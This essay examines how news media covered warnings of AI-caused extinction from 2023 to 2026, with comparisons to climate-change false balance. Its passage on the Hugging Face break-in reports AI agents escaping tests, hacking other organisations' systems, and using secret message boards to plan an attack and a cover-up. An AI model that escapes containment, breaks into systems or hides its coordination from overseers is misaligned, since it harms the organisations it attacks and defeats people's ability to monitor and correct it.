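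Overrepresentation of worried researchers can't explain the survey's headline figure of 5%. Grace's best evidence for this is that the median was also 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of machines smarter than people. These researchers are unlikely to have joined the survey because they were worried.

The same result suggests that the 5% may owe little to expertise, since people who had barely considered the subject gave the same median as everyone else. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) supports this with a survey of AI experts, many of whom were highly skilled in machine learning but had little exposure to the main concepts of AI safety. ("P(doom)" is an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.)

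Small changes in a question's wording can also have large effects on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites Grace's research on when AI will match people, in which researchers' median date differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question concerned human-level machines or the "full automation of labor". If forecasts of a technical milestone vary this much, estimates of extinction risk are unlikely to be precise.

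Grace accepts that the answers are rough guesses, but reasonably defends them because they disprove what people used to claim, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. They also disprove the opposite claim, that researchers generally expect doom, because at least half of those who answered the 2023 question put the chance at 5% or less.

Whom a survey asks can matter even more than how it words the question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked people at a Harvard University event on the subject a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event, their median answer was between 40% and 60%, about ten times that of the AI researchers. The audience had chosen to attend, and AI had advanced for over two years between the two surveys. A reporter who looks for sources at such events will meet people far more worried than the average researcher.

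### Why "quote the experts" is not enough

Reporters can check a source's claims about climate change against a documented scientific consensus, but guesses about the risk of extinction from AI vary widely, and reporters must also decide whose guesses to take seriously.

People who build AI know how the systems work, but the 2025 survey suggests that many haven't studied how such systems might escape control. AI safety specialists have studied it, but many chose the field because they were already worried, and a poll of them can't show how much of their concern comes from what they learned. Reporters who leave them out ignore the people who have thought about the question most, but relying on them alone would give a self-selected sample, as asking only the Harvard audience would.

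The most eminent AI researchers disagree about the risk too. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that AI could be catastrophic, but LeCun says he isn't worried. A reporter who knows only one of the three could report that founder's view honestly and still mislead readers about what others in the field think.

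A short label for a source can leave out what readers need to judge that person. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The article's one-line summary called Christiano an "author". He worked on safety at OpenAI until 2021, when he left to found a nonprofit that works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Readers who know this background have a reason to take him seriously, and they also know that he has spent his career on this danger.

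### The case against insiders

The science writer Philip Ball thinks reporters have given people in the industry far too much authority. In *Prospect*, he describes Hinton's interview with the BBC's *Newsnight* on 9 September 2026. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years above 10%. Hinton called this estimate "not unreasonable", and the presenter, Victoria Derbyshire, replied "Wow. Oh my god."

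Ball complains that nobody asked how Hubinger had arrived at his number. A presenter who knew the surveys could have pressed further. Many researchers also say 10%, but the main survey question has no deadline and includes outcomes that people survive. Hubinger gave 10% to a worse outcome within a decade, which is a much bolder claim. A better-informed presenter could therefore have produced a different interview with the same guest, which counts against the view that sources determine the story and reporters' knowledge hardly matters.

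In *The New World*, Ball adds that success in one field doesn't make someone an authority in another. He says that Hinton's remarks about consciousness dismay cognitive scientists. He reports that drug developers reacted similarly when Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, forecast that AI could eliminate all disease in a decade or so. These are good reasons to ask a relevant specialist. But nobody has spent years watching forecasts of extinction caused by AI succeed or fail, as drug developers have with forecasts about curing disease.

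Ball's own choice of sources shows how much a source can change a story. Many reports said the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face had "gone rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI's engineers had turned off the usual safeguards and accidentally left the agents a route to the internet. In her account, OpenAI had poor security. That is compatible with the warnings about AI risk, because people have reason to worry about future systems if a company can't contain its current ones.

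He also argues that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong, which should make reporters wary of new ones. But reporters who preferred sceptics didn't always do better. Vicsek and colleagues note that in June 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that researchers thought it was "time to reset expectations" for AI. OpenAI released ChatGPT five months later. Ball doesn't attempt a fair comparison, which would score the forecasts of insiders and critics in the same way.

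Others object more to what the sources believe than to where they work. In the article that Downes quotes, Jeff Jarvis complains that news media treat company heads as intellectuals as well as experts, and argues that reporters should investigate their philosophy instead of their warnings. He calls this philosophy TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements that include transhumanism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres popularised the term. Downes calls Jarvis's article "overstated and even crude" but "not wrong".

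In *L'IA va tous nous tuer*, the French media critic Thibault Prévost (2026) called the September coverage a journalistic failure that delighted the industry.

In *Who Is Behind the AI/Existential Risk Scare?*, Josh Marshall, the founder of Talking Points Memo, writes that he kept coming across rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists both among the people who develop AI and among those who warn about it. He is unsure what follows from this overlap. If he is right about it, a reporter who quotes a worried developer and a worried safety campaigner may not have found two independent sources.

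If nine people's estimates all correlate with one another at 0.5, averaging them is only as informative as averaging 1.8 independent estimates (9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5)). Nobody has measured the real correlation among the people who issue warnings about AI, so 0.5 is only an illustration. Critics of the warnings also borrow one another's arguments and terms, so their views aren't fully independent either.

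A shared background doesn't make a claim false. When a friend told Marshall that the strangeness of these movements didn't mean the risks were imaginary, he agreed. He then wrote in Talking Points Memo that if this group's members aren't reliable narrators, "I'm not clear who the reliable narrators are." He thought the RAND report his friend recommended contained many assumptions about existential risk that he didn't understand, but he found some of its proposals sensible, such as making sure that new systems are safe before anyone builds them or makes them widely available. In another post, *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, he sent readers to Marcus, whom he called a highly respected critic of AI. Reporters can also quote a knowledgeable sceptic, but that doesn't tell readers which view is more reliable.

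### Sincerity and inside knowledge

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answers the charge that warnings are a form of marketing by pointing out that most of the researchers in the 2024 survey were academics with no company affiliation. AI Impacts found medians of at least 5% among both industry and academic researchers in 2023. These results are some evidence against Ball's claim that the extinction story is "imposed by the AI industry itself". Academics could have absorbed the idea from the industry, but they can worry about it without sharing the industry's financial interests.

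Some people have also risked or given up money to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80%. Alexander thinks Coxon probably gave up millions. Such sacrifices are good evidence that people are sincere but much weaker evidence that they are right, since people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Ball himself accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

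Alexander's other main example is Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who took part in a long discussion about the dangers of superintelligence in October 2013. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed then, so Amodei can't have invented the danger to sell their products or learned of it from their research. The example therefore counts against the marketing theory but supports Marshall's suspicion that many people in AI brought their beliefs with them.

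Critics of the warnings can have financial interests too. LeCun, who isn't worried, runs an AI company worth $3 billion. Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups opposed to regulation promoted many of the attacks on people who spoke out that September. He concedes that well-funded groups also promote the warnings. Distrusting everyone with a stake would rule out sources on both sides, so it is more practical for reporters to disclose the stakes.

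Insiders can also know things that outsiders don't. Coxon had worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of text. In a post that Zeteo reproduced, he said that many executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press and express more fear in private. If so, these people are more worried than their quotations in the news suggest. Reporters could check this by speaking to his former colleagues off the record.

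But when CNN asked Coxon how AI could lead to extinction, he pointed to the OpenAI hack, which was already public. Ball said he could have told that story himself. Coxon may well have known more than he said, but viewers could judge only the evidence he gave.

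## How extinction warnings reached the news, 2023 to 2026

Little in Jacob Coxon's warning of September 2026 was new. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counted at least four earlier resignations or joint statements over AI safety since 2023, and noted that more senior people had already said much the same. None of these earlier warnings reached as many people as Coxon's. Comparing the episodes helps show what makes such a warning a major story and how much reporters' knowledge contributes.

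### Spring 2023

Three warnings reached the news within ten weeks. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked developers in an open letter to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) says more than 30,000 "experts" signed it, which exaggerates their authority because anyone could sign online.

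On 1 May, Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Geoffrey Hinton had left Google so that he could speak freely about the risks of AI. Hinton said he had once thought AGI was decades away but no longer did. Lichtenberg also dates Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance of catastrophe to this interview, but Hinton gave those figures later. Metz is a specialist who wrote more than 200 of the articles in Nguyen and Hekman's study, so one of the most influential warnings of 2023 reached the public through one of the most experienced AI reporters. This does not fit the view that such stories come from reporters who know too little.

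The statement on the risk of extinction followed on 30 May. It was only 22 words long because its signatories disagreed about what the threat might look like. Columbia Journalism Review quotes Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety organised it, as saying that a long list of proposed remedies "dilutes the message". The signatories included Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had recently asked Congress to regulate AI. The statement gave reporters no mechanism, date or probability to check, but they could report who had signed and ask other people what they thought. *TIME*'s "THE END OF HUMANITY" cover appeared in June.

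Journalists quoted critics of the warnings almost immediately. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, tweeted that AI companies were shouting "Look a monster!" to distract people from practices such as data theft and heavy energy use. Sara Goudarzi quoted the tweet in a fairly sceptical article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a small magazine about threats to civilisation, and noted the harm AI was already doing. Weeks earlier, the *Bulletin*'s chief executive, who could consult the same experts as Goudarzi, had co-written an alarming *Newsweek* article headlined "AI Is the Nuclear Bomb of the 21st Century". The *Bulletin*'s editor, John Mecklin, saw no conflict, since the magazine's staff and contributors had always disagreed about such subjects.

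Attention to extinction warnings then faded. In March 2026 the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wrote that people had "stopped talking about the end of the world" and started using AI to plan their children's birthday parties. This was an impression, not based on a count, but it fits Lichtenberg's account of the modest response to warnings in 2024 and early 2026.

### The 2025 argument over AGI

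The next dispute was over whether newspapers should report that AGI was near. In March 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein published a conversation with Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI. Klein said that "person after person" in government and at AI companies had been telling him they expected AGI within two or three years. Kevin Roose, the paper's technology columnist, then wrote that what was happening in AI was "bigger than most people understand".

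Columbia Journalism Review asked the critic Max Read how literally to take such predictions. Read objected mainly to the term "AGI", which he said has no accepted, measurable definition. He said that talk of its arrival makes readers imagine a single moment when the monster wakes, as in *Frankenstein*. He added that journalists who treated AGI as a real threshold were doing Altman a favour, because OpenAI's contract with Microsoft at the time allowed it to end their partnership once its board declared that it had achieved AGI. Read accepted that people in the industry do speak this way, but he thought journalists should keep some distance from the industry's vocabulary and could do so without denying that AI is powerful.

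Read also denied that journalists were underestimating AI. He said that the best-known technology columnists at the biggest newspapers were plainly not sceptics, but that someone like Roose gets so many hostile replies on social media that scepticism seems to be everywhere. Shakeel Hashim had the opposite impression, that most journalists scoff at AGI. Both could be right if a few prominent columnists believe in AGI and most of their colleagues don't.

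Later events supported each side on a different point. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described "breathtaking leaps" within a year in AI's autonomy, its hacking skills and its ability to speed up AI research, so Klein and Roose were right to tell their colleagues to pay attention. But in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the chips that AI runs on, greeted a new OpenAI model with the words "AGI has arrived". As Read had complained, reporters cannot check such a claim without an agreed definition of AGI.

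Klein relied mostly on what insiders told him, so his case fits the claim that reporters' sources shape their coverage better than the claim that their knowledge does. Roose and Read had both followed the industry for years but disagreed about how to write about it, so expertise did not settle that question for them either.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI first reported its agents' attack on Hugging Face in late July 2026. A month later it disclosed more, and outside researchers published a 91-page report. According to Futrelle, the agents had built secret message boards, where they left tens of thousands of messages and planned the attack and then a cover-up. Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations'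 systems. On 11 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had attacked RubyGems, a store of code that programmers across the software industry use.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition asking the American government to help "deliberately pace" AI development. On 7 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. When Coxon resigned, reporters already had a documented incident and a series of warnings to connect with the resignation.

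### Coxon's resignation

Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, posted his resignation on X on the night of Tuesday 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were racing ahead regardless. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, Associated Press, 2026) and *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) both date the post to Tuesday, but *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) dates it to Monday.

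He had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, but accounts also differ on how long he was at Anthropic. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had been there for four months. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) dates his move to July 2026, which would mean he was there for about two months. Four months is more likely, because he told Axios that Anthropic's shares vest after six months and that he left two months before his would have.

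ABC News' *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace* (2026) mistakenly called Coxon a "former safety researcher", which might change how readers judge him. Coxon had helped to make AI systems more capable, whereas a safety researcher would have studied how AI could escape control. He therefore had less expertise in the danger than the label implied, but he was also less likely to have joined the industry because he feared that danger.

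Writers also disagree about his money. Bode says he had already "made a small fortune", while Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, praised him for giving up his Anthropic shares. Axios reported that he kept equity in OpenAI. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. If his warning led to rules that slowed OpenAI down, he could lose money.

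Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, made the story much bigger within hours by replying on X that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, the computer scientist Cal Newport found this more shocking than the resignation, because former employees had made such claims before. According to Axios, many people saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, as either a terrible blunder or calculated "fear marketing".

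TechSpot reported that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low, but worried about superintelligence that might emerge once AI systems start to improve themselves. A report that gives his 10% estimate without this qualification makes it sound as though the chatbots people already use might kill them.

### What the news organisations ran

The first reports were fairly restrained, but they drew on a narrow group of people. Huamani quoted only Coxon and a statement from Anthropic, and wrote that "some" AI developers believe the technology could threaten human life by 2030. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* cited Coxon, Hubinger, Pachocki, Altman, Huang, Senator Bernie Sanders and President Trump, all of whom work in the AI industry or in politics. Neither report quoted an independent scientist who could say whether the fear was reasonable. Indexing predicts this, though reporters with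 a few hours to cover a resignation will naturally start with the people involved.

Specialists soon examined Coxon's claims more critically. Forlini, who covers AI for *Fortune*, complained on 10 September that he offered "no proof" and no examples that regulators could act on. She quoted Ian Krietzberg, an AI correspondent at Puck News, who said that Coxon was "not blowing the whistle" because he had revealed no private information about either company. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused Coxon of "vagueposting" and thought the resulting fear would lead to terrible policy. Forlini disagreed with critics who said he had done more harm than good, and called the risk "an incredibly serious issue". Her article supports both the lack-of-knowledge and the knowledge versions, since she is a specialist who demanded evidence and still took the danger seriously.

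By questioning Coxon, Axios also learned that his accusation against Anthropic was much weaker than it appeared in his posts. He had written that neither company was "acting responsibly", but he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He was worried that the pressure to race would make it do so in future.

American television covered the story from the start. Fox News interviewed Coxon on *Special Report* on 9 September. The Daily Wire's *Only a few people win from AI hysteria* reproduces a clip in which he called AI "possibly the most dangerous technology that humanity has ever created". On 13 September, he told George Stephanopoulos on ABC that the response had surprised him and showed that the moment was "ripe for this sort of chat".

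By then the warnings were coming from the heads of AI companies as well as from a young researcher. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a 3,800-word essay that called for slower development. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over "the entire internet". Altman agreed publicly that companies should pace themselves. On 14 September NBC's *Today* opened with "Doomsday warning!" The wording was alarming, but the presenter, Savannah Guthrie, accurately reported that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown.

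Some mistakes made the story sound bigger than it was. Huamani wrote that Coxon's posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight", but Axios and *Fortune* counted views. One person can view a post several times, so the number of people was probably much lower. Another mistake weakened the story. On 15 September, according to Fox News, ABC's David Muir attributed the 10% estimate to "a former AI researcher". Hubinger, who made the estimate, still led a safety team at Anthropic, and much of its force came from his being a current employee.

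### Trump's "hoax"

On 14 September, Trump posted that "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity, and all other things bad" was "a HOAX", according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026). He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also called himself "the Hoax Buster", in a post quoted in RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026), and compared the fear of AI with warnings about climate change. A week later, he again assured people that robots would not attack them, according to Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026).

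Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, noted that Trump had repeatedly used the same word before, including for the investigation into his campaign's links with Russia and for his impeachments. David Sacks, an influential adviser to Trump on AI, had already blamed alarm about the technology on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. He and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" timed for the election. This is the most extreme version of the affiliation claim, extended from reporters to the whole debate. Basu reports no evidence for it.

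Trump and the industry's critics on the left dismissed the warnings for incompatible reasons. Bode thinks companies talk of doom because it helps them sell software and win protective laws. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". Bode's explanation makes little sense if strict regulation would ruin the companies, but companies that expect to write the rules themselves would have a reason to ask for them. Reporters could have compared the particular rules that Amodei and Altman wanted with their companies' interests. Readers would have learned more from that than from another exchange about whether the danger was real.

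Trump's posts also made AI extinction risk a story about the president, so political reporters who did not usually cover AI had to write about it.

### The critics and a reply

Journalists soon began to examine their own coverage. The American radio programme On the Media released *How Extinction Entered the AI Debate* on 19 September 2026, and Linehan (2026) complained in an *Irish Times* column, *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, that the coverage left people "uncomfortably short on answers".

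Bode was harsher, writing that Coxon and others had provided "zero evidence" that software was about to kill everyone, yet *The New York Times* had presented the resignation to its listeners as an act of "rebellion". He also asked why reporters had relied on someone who had been at Anthropic for only four months. Bode is right that Coxon revealed almost nothing, as Krietzberg and Forlini had already pointed out. But he leaves out that Coxon had worked at two companies over three years, and "zero evidence" is too strong because the coverage followed a documented attack by escaped agents.

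Lennard (2026) argued in *The Intercept* article *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that warnings about extinction let company heads avoid dealing with the damage AI already does, whether or not they believe the warnings. She found the timing suspicious, because opposition to data centres was growing and New York had just banned AI from many of its classrooms. Marx (2026) made a similar argument in *The media has the AI threat all wrong*, using the case of someone who had explored violent scenarios with ChatGPT and who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. OpenAI had earlier banned the killer's account but had not told the authorities, and a second account stayed open. Marx thinks cases like this deserve the attention that reporters gave to science fiction.

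This is essentially Bender's argument from 2023. Its claim that company heads benefit if people discuss extinction instead of present harms is plausible. Its other claim, that coverage of extinction reduces attention to those harms, gets little support from the events of September 2026. *Mother Jones* published its investigation of the second account on 24 September, two days after *The Guardian* reported that British Columbia was suing OpenAI. *The Philadelphia Inquirer* discussed data centres, electricity bills and jobs in its report on Coxon's resignation. Present harms may still have received a smaller share of attention overall, but detecting that would take a count of stories. Experiments have also tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about other harms.

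Lichtenberg suggests that present harms helped the extinction story to spread. By September, polls had found majorities against new data centres, and he thinks people who were already angry with the industry were more willing to believe that it might destroy them. His evidence is that opinion turned before Coxon's post, which fits the theory but cannot prove it.

The Fox News column complained that the networks offered "forecasts, not facts". The column has a point about tone, since "Doomsday warning!" alarms viewers before they learn anything else. But the guest on *Today* supported his alarm by describing the Hugging Face attack, which had already happened. Fox News had itself broadcast Coxon's warning five days before the NBC programme that the column mocked.

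Futrelle replied in *The Nation* to people who considered the alarm foolish by comparing the hacks to cockroaches. Someone who sees one in a kitchen, he argued, should assume there are more. Later disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI supported him on that point and justified prominent coverage of how AI companies contain their systems. Warnings of extinction, however, also depend on predictions about more capable agents. Futrelle himself says the agents at Hugging Face showed no superhuman intelligence, and Cotra's "more than 50% of the way" is an expert's judgement rather than a measurement.

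### Reporters' knowledge and the news itself

Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril". Lichtenberg reports that his post drew about 1 million views in 48 hours. Coxon's post on resigning from the same company seven months later drew more than 100 million within days. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 had drawn 6.1 million. Views on X are a poor measure of news coverage, but the hundredfold difference between Sharma's post and Coxon's needs an explanation.

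Reporters' knowledge of AI is unlikely to explain why this warning became so much bigger news between February and September. Most of the journalists who covered AI in September were already journalists in February, with much the same training, friends and funders. Something that stays nearly constant can't explain a sudden change, so explanations based on reporters' lack of knowledge, their knowledge or their affiliations all fail here. They could still explain how particular reporters wrote about the warning once it was bigger news.

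The sourcing explanation fits better because the sources did change. Sharma had no serving colleague who, like Hubinger, publicly confirmed the fear and put a number on it. Within a week, Amodei, Altman and Trump had joined the discussion, so a reporter who simply followed the most powerful people would have written about extinction. But those people were also reacting to events. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason for slowing down, so the attack may have prompted both the sources' statements and the coverage.

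Chance may also have played a part. Lichtenberg cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible the more often they hear it, so more people repeat it. An early boost from a few popular accounts could start one. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience does not show whether he was right.

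Studying September 2026 more closely would not separate these causes, because every reporter received the same news at the same time. Suppose a newspaper's AI specialists treated extinction as a serious possibility in 20% of their AI articles before the resignation and 60% after it, while its generalists went from 5% to 45%. Both shares rose by 40 percentage points, so the resignation would be the likely cause of the rise. A researcher who looked only at the weeks after the resignation would see 60% against 45% and might credit the specialists' knowledge with a large effect. The earlier figures would show that the 15-point gap already existed, but not whether it came from what the specialists knew, whom they had met or why they had chosen the subject.

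Editors also complicate the comparison by choosing who covers each story. At the Associated Press, Huamani reported Coxon's resignation, and Josh Boak, who covers the White House, reported Trump's reply. Boak's article gives more space to politics and Huamani's to the companies, but they were also covering different events. To isolate the effect of reporters' knowledge, an editor would have to assign the same story to specialists and generalists, ideally chosen at random.

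## Climate coverage: false balance and its decline

In December 2024, Shakeel Hashim argued in *The media reckons with AGI* that journalists risked repeating with AI a mistake they had made with climate change. In 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that man-made climate change was real, imminent and potentially catastrophic. Hashim wrote that for decades afterwards journalists "peddled both-sidesism" instead of taking the scientific consensus seriously. He said this had "undoubtedly" led the public and politicians to care less than they should have, and that newsrooms had begun to cover climate change properly only in recent years.

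Hashim was writing mainly about AGI and mentioned catastrophic risks only briefly, but his comparison could apply to extinction warnings too. The comparison depends on whether he describes climate coverage accurately and whether AI is similar enough to climate change for the same lesson to hold.

### What newspapers did with Hansen's warning

*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) provides the best-known evidence of false balance in climate news. Boykoff and Boykoff analysed a random sample of 636 news stories about global warming published from 1988 to 2002 in the *Los Angeles Times*, *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. Of these, 340 dealt with whether people were causing the warming. The researchers recorded whether each story presented only the case for a human cause, presented both sides but favoured a human cause, gave both sides "roughly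 equal attention", or presented both sides but favoured doubt. Just under 53% gave both sides roughly equal attention.

The researchers compared this with the position of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, that people were contributing to the warming. By that standard, a story that gave both sides equal space misled readers even if every quotation was accurate. In 1995, for example, a *Washington Post* article set the fears of the president of the Maldives, a country threatened by rising seas, against an astrophysicist's view that the man-made greenhouse theory would probably prove "the biggest scientific gaffe of the century".

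The yearly figures contradict part of Hashim's account, because journalists did respond to Hansen's warning at first. In 1988 and 1989, the vast majority of stories emphasised the human contribution, and coverage did not differ significantly from the scientific consensus. Balanced stories became common only in 1990.

A change in sources explains the shift better than ignorance does, since reporters can hardly have known less about the climate in 1990 than in 1988. George H. W. Bush promised in his 1988 presidential campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect", but by 1990 his government was arguing that the evidence was too unclear for strong measures. Boykoff and Boykoff cite Wilkins, who found that scientists were the most cited sources in 1988 but that government officials overtook them in 1989 and 1990, as indexing predicts. A small group of sceptical scientists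 also became regular sources.

Fossil fuel companies later tried to prolong the dispute. In 1998 a draft plan leaked from a group that met at the American Petroleum Institute and included big oil companies and conservative policy organisations. The group wanted to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views, train them in public relations and spend $600,000 on influencing journalists. It would judge its success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science.

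Reporters' lack of knowledge may still have made them easier to influence. Boykoff and Boykoff quote Dunwoody and Peters, who described balance as "a surrogate for validity checks" because even a trained science writer has too little time and expertise to check a scientist's claims. But comparisons between countries suggest that ignorance wasn't the main cause of false balance. In *Cross national comparison of the presence of climate scepticism*, Painter (2020) examined newspapers in six countries from 2007 to 2010 and found that people who doubted the world was warming appeared almost exclusively in the American and British ones. In *Climate media amidst technopolitical change*, Wetts, Morris and colleagues (2025) report that sceptics also appear much less often in the media of poorer countries, many of which have far fewer specialist climate reporters. If ignorance were the main cause,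 those countries should have had more false balance. They differ from the United States in many other ways, but the pattern makes sense if reporters quote sceptics mostly where sceptics are organised and politically powerful.

Boykoff and Boykoff found that 78% of the stories they examined gave roughly equal attention to cautious or voluntary responses to global warming and to urgent or mandatory ones, and they counted this as bias too. Inkstain's *Boykoff Revisited* (2008), a blog post that accepted their findings about the science, objected that they had confused what the science says with what people ought to do. The objection is a good one, because scientists can establish what carbon dioxide does to the climate, but the choice between a tax and a voluntary scheme also depends on costs and values. Likewise, the fact that experts think AI is dangerous does not by itself make it false balance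 to give equal space to supporters and opponents of a pause in AI development.

### How false balance declined

McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, found far less false balance in later coverage. They coded 4,856 articles from 17 newspapers in Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, of which 2,662 took a view on what causes climate change.

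| How the article treats the cause of warming | Four US newspapers, 1988–2002 | 17 newspapers in five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human activity only | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| Mostly favours a human cause | 35.3% | 90.0% |
| Gives both sides equal weight | 52.6% | 5.6% |
| Mostly favours doubt | 6.2% | 4.2% |

Differences in method explain part of the change. McAllister and colleagues counted an article as accurate if it simply took human-caused warming for granted, as a 2009 *New York Times* report on a senator's plans for an emissions law did. When coverage moves from science to policy, more articles take it for granted and fewer have a reason to quote both sides. The team also included letters and editorials, which the earlier study left out, and did not cover the *Los Angeles Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*.

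These differences are unlikely to account for a fall from 53% to 6%. *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*, which published 70% of the stories from which Boykoff and Boykoff drew their sample, were both over 91% accurate in the later study. McAllister and colleagues also describe research by Maxwell Boykoff on the years in between, which found that American newspapers still diverged from the scientific consensus in 2003 and 2004 but did so less over the next two years. British newspapers did not diverge significantly in any of the four years.

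In leading American newspapers, false balance about the cause of warming lasted from 1990 until about 2004. Hashim is right that the failure was long, but it was shorter than he suggests and had largely ended almost twenty years before he wrote. Other researchers cited the 2004 study 808 times between 2016 and 2021, often making the same mistake of treating it as evidence that the problem continued.

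Some newspapers were much less accurate than the average. Canada's *National Post*, Sydney's *Daily Telegraph* and Britain's *Daily Mail*, all right-leaning, gave equal weight to doubt or favoured it in more than a quarter of their relevant articles. The *Toronto Star* did so in under 3%. Coverage was least accurate in 2010, soon after hackers released climate scientists' emails from the University of East Anglia, and most accurate in 2015, when governments negotiated the Paris Agreement.

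Much of the argument has since moved from science to policy. Rachel Wetts, a sociologist at Brown University, found that press releases opposing climate action received about twice as much coverage in three American newspapers as those supporting it. In Popular Science's *Major news outlets are handing the mic to big business*, she said this suggested that false balance was "alive and well". But the advantage she found for opponents isn't false balance, because the coverage wasn't equal and no scientific consensus determines how much space each policy deserves.

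### Contrarians and politicians in the news

Counts of the people named in climate news at first seem to contradict the finding that coverage became accurate. *Discrepancy in scientific authority and media visibility of climate change scientists* (Petersen, Vincent and Westerling, 2019) compared how often 386 "contrarians", who publicly oppose the consensus on climate change, and the 386 most-cited climate scientists appeared in about 100,000 English-language media articles published up to 2016. Contrarians appeared in 26,072 articles, 49% more than the 17,530 in which scientists appeared. In 30 mainstream outlets the two groups were almost equal, with contrarians in 2,482 articles and scientists in 2,463.

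Many of the contrarians were politicians or business people, whom reporters may mention for reasons that have little to do with science. Petersen and colleagues therefore also compared the 224 contrarians who had published academic research with the 224 most-cited scientists. In mainstream outlets, the scientists received 38% more coverage.

Even the near-equality between the full groups doesn't mean that contrarians received half the attention, because the researchers tried to list all the important contrarians, while many climate scientists outside the top 386 also speak to reporters. An article that quoted one contrarian and three of these other scientists would count only for the contrarian. Petersen and colleagues explained in a 2020 addendum that they counted every mention of a name, whatever the context, so an article exposing a contrarian's errors would increase that person's total.

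They took the contrarians' names partly from a website that documents climate disinformation, which is likely to list people who are already prominent in the media. They therefore say in the addendum that merely showing contrarians to be more visible would be "tautological". But this selection cannot explain why contrarians did so much better in the full collection than in mainstream outlets, since they used the same lists for both. The 30 mainstream outlets supplied only 11% of the articles. A researcher who studied newspapers alone would have missed most of the contrarians' publicity, just as counts of newspaper articles about AI miss the videos and podcasts that now worry Nirit Weiss-Blatt.

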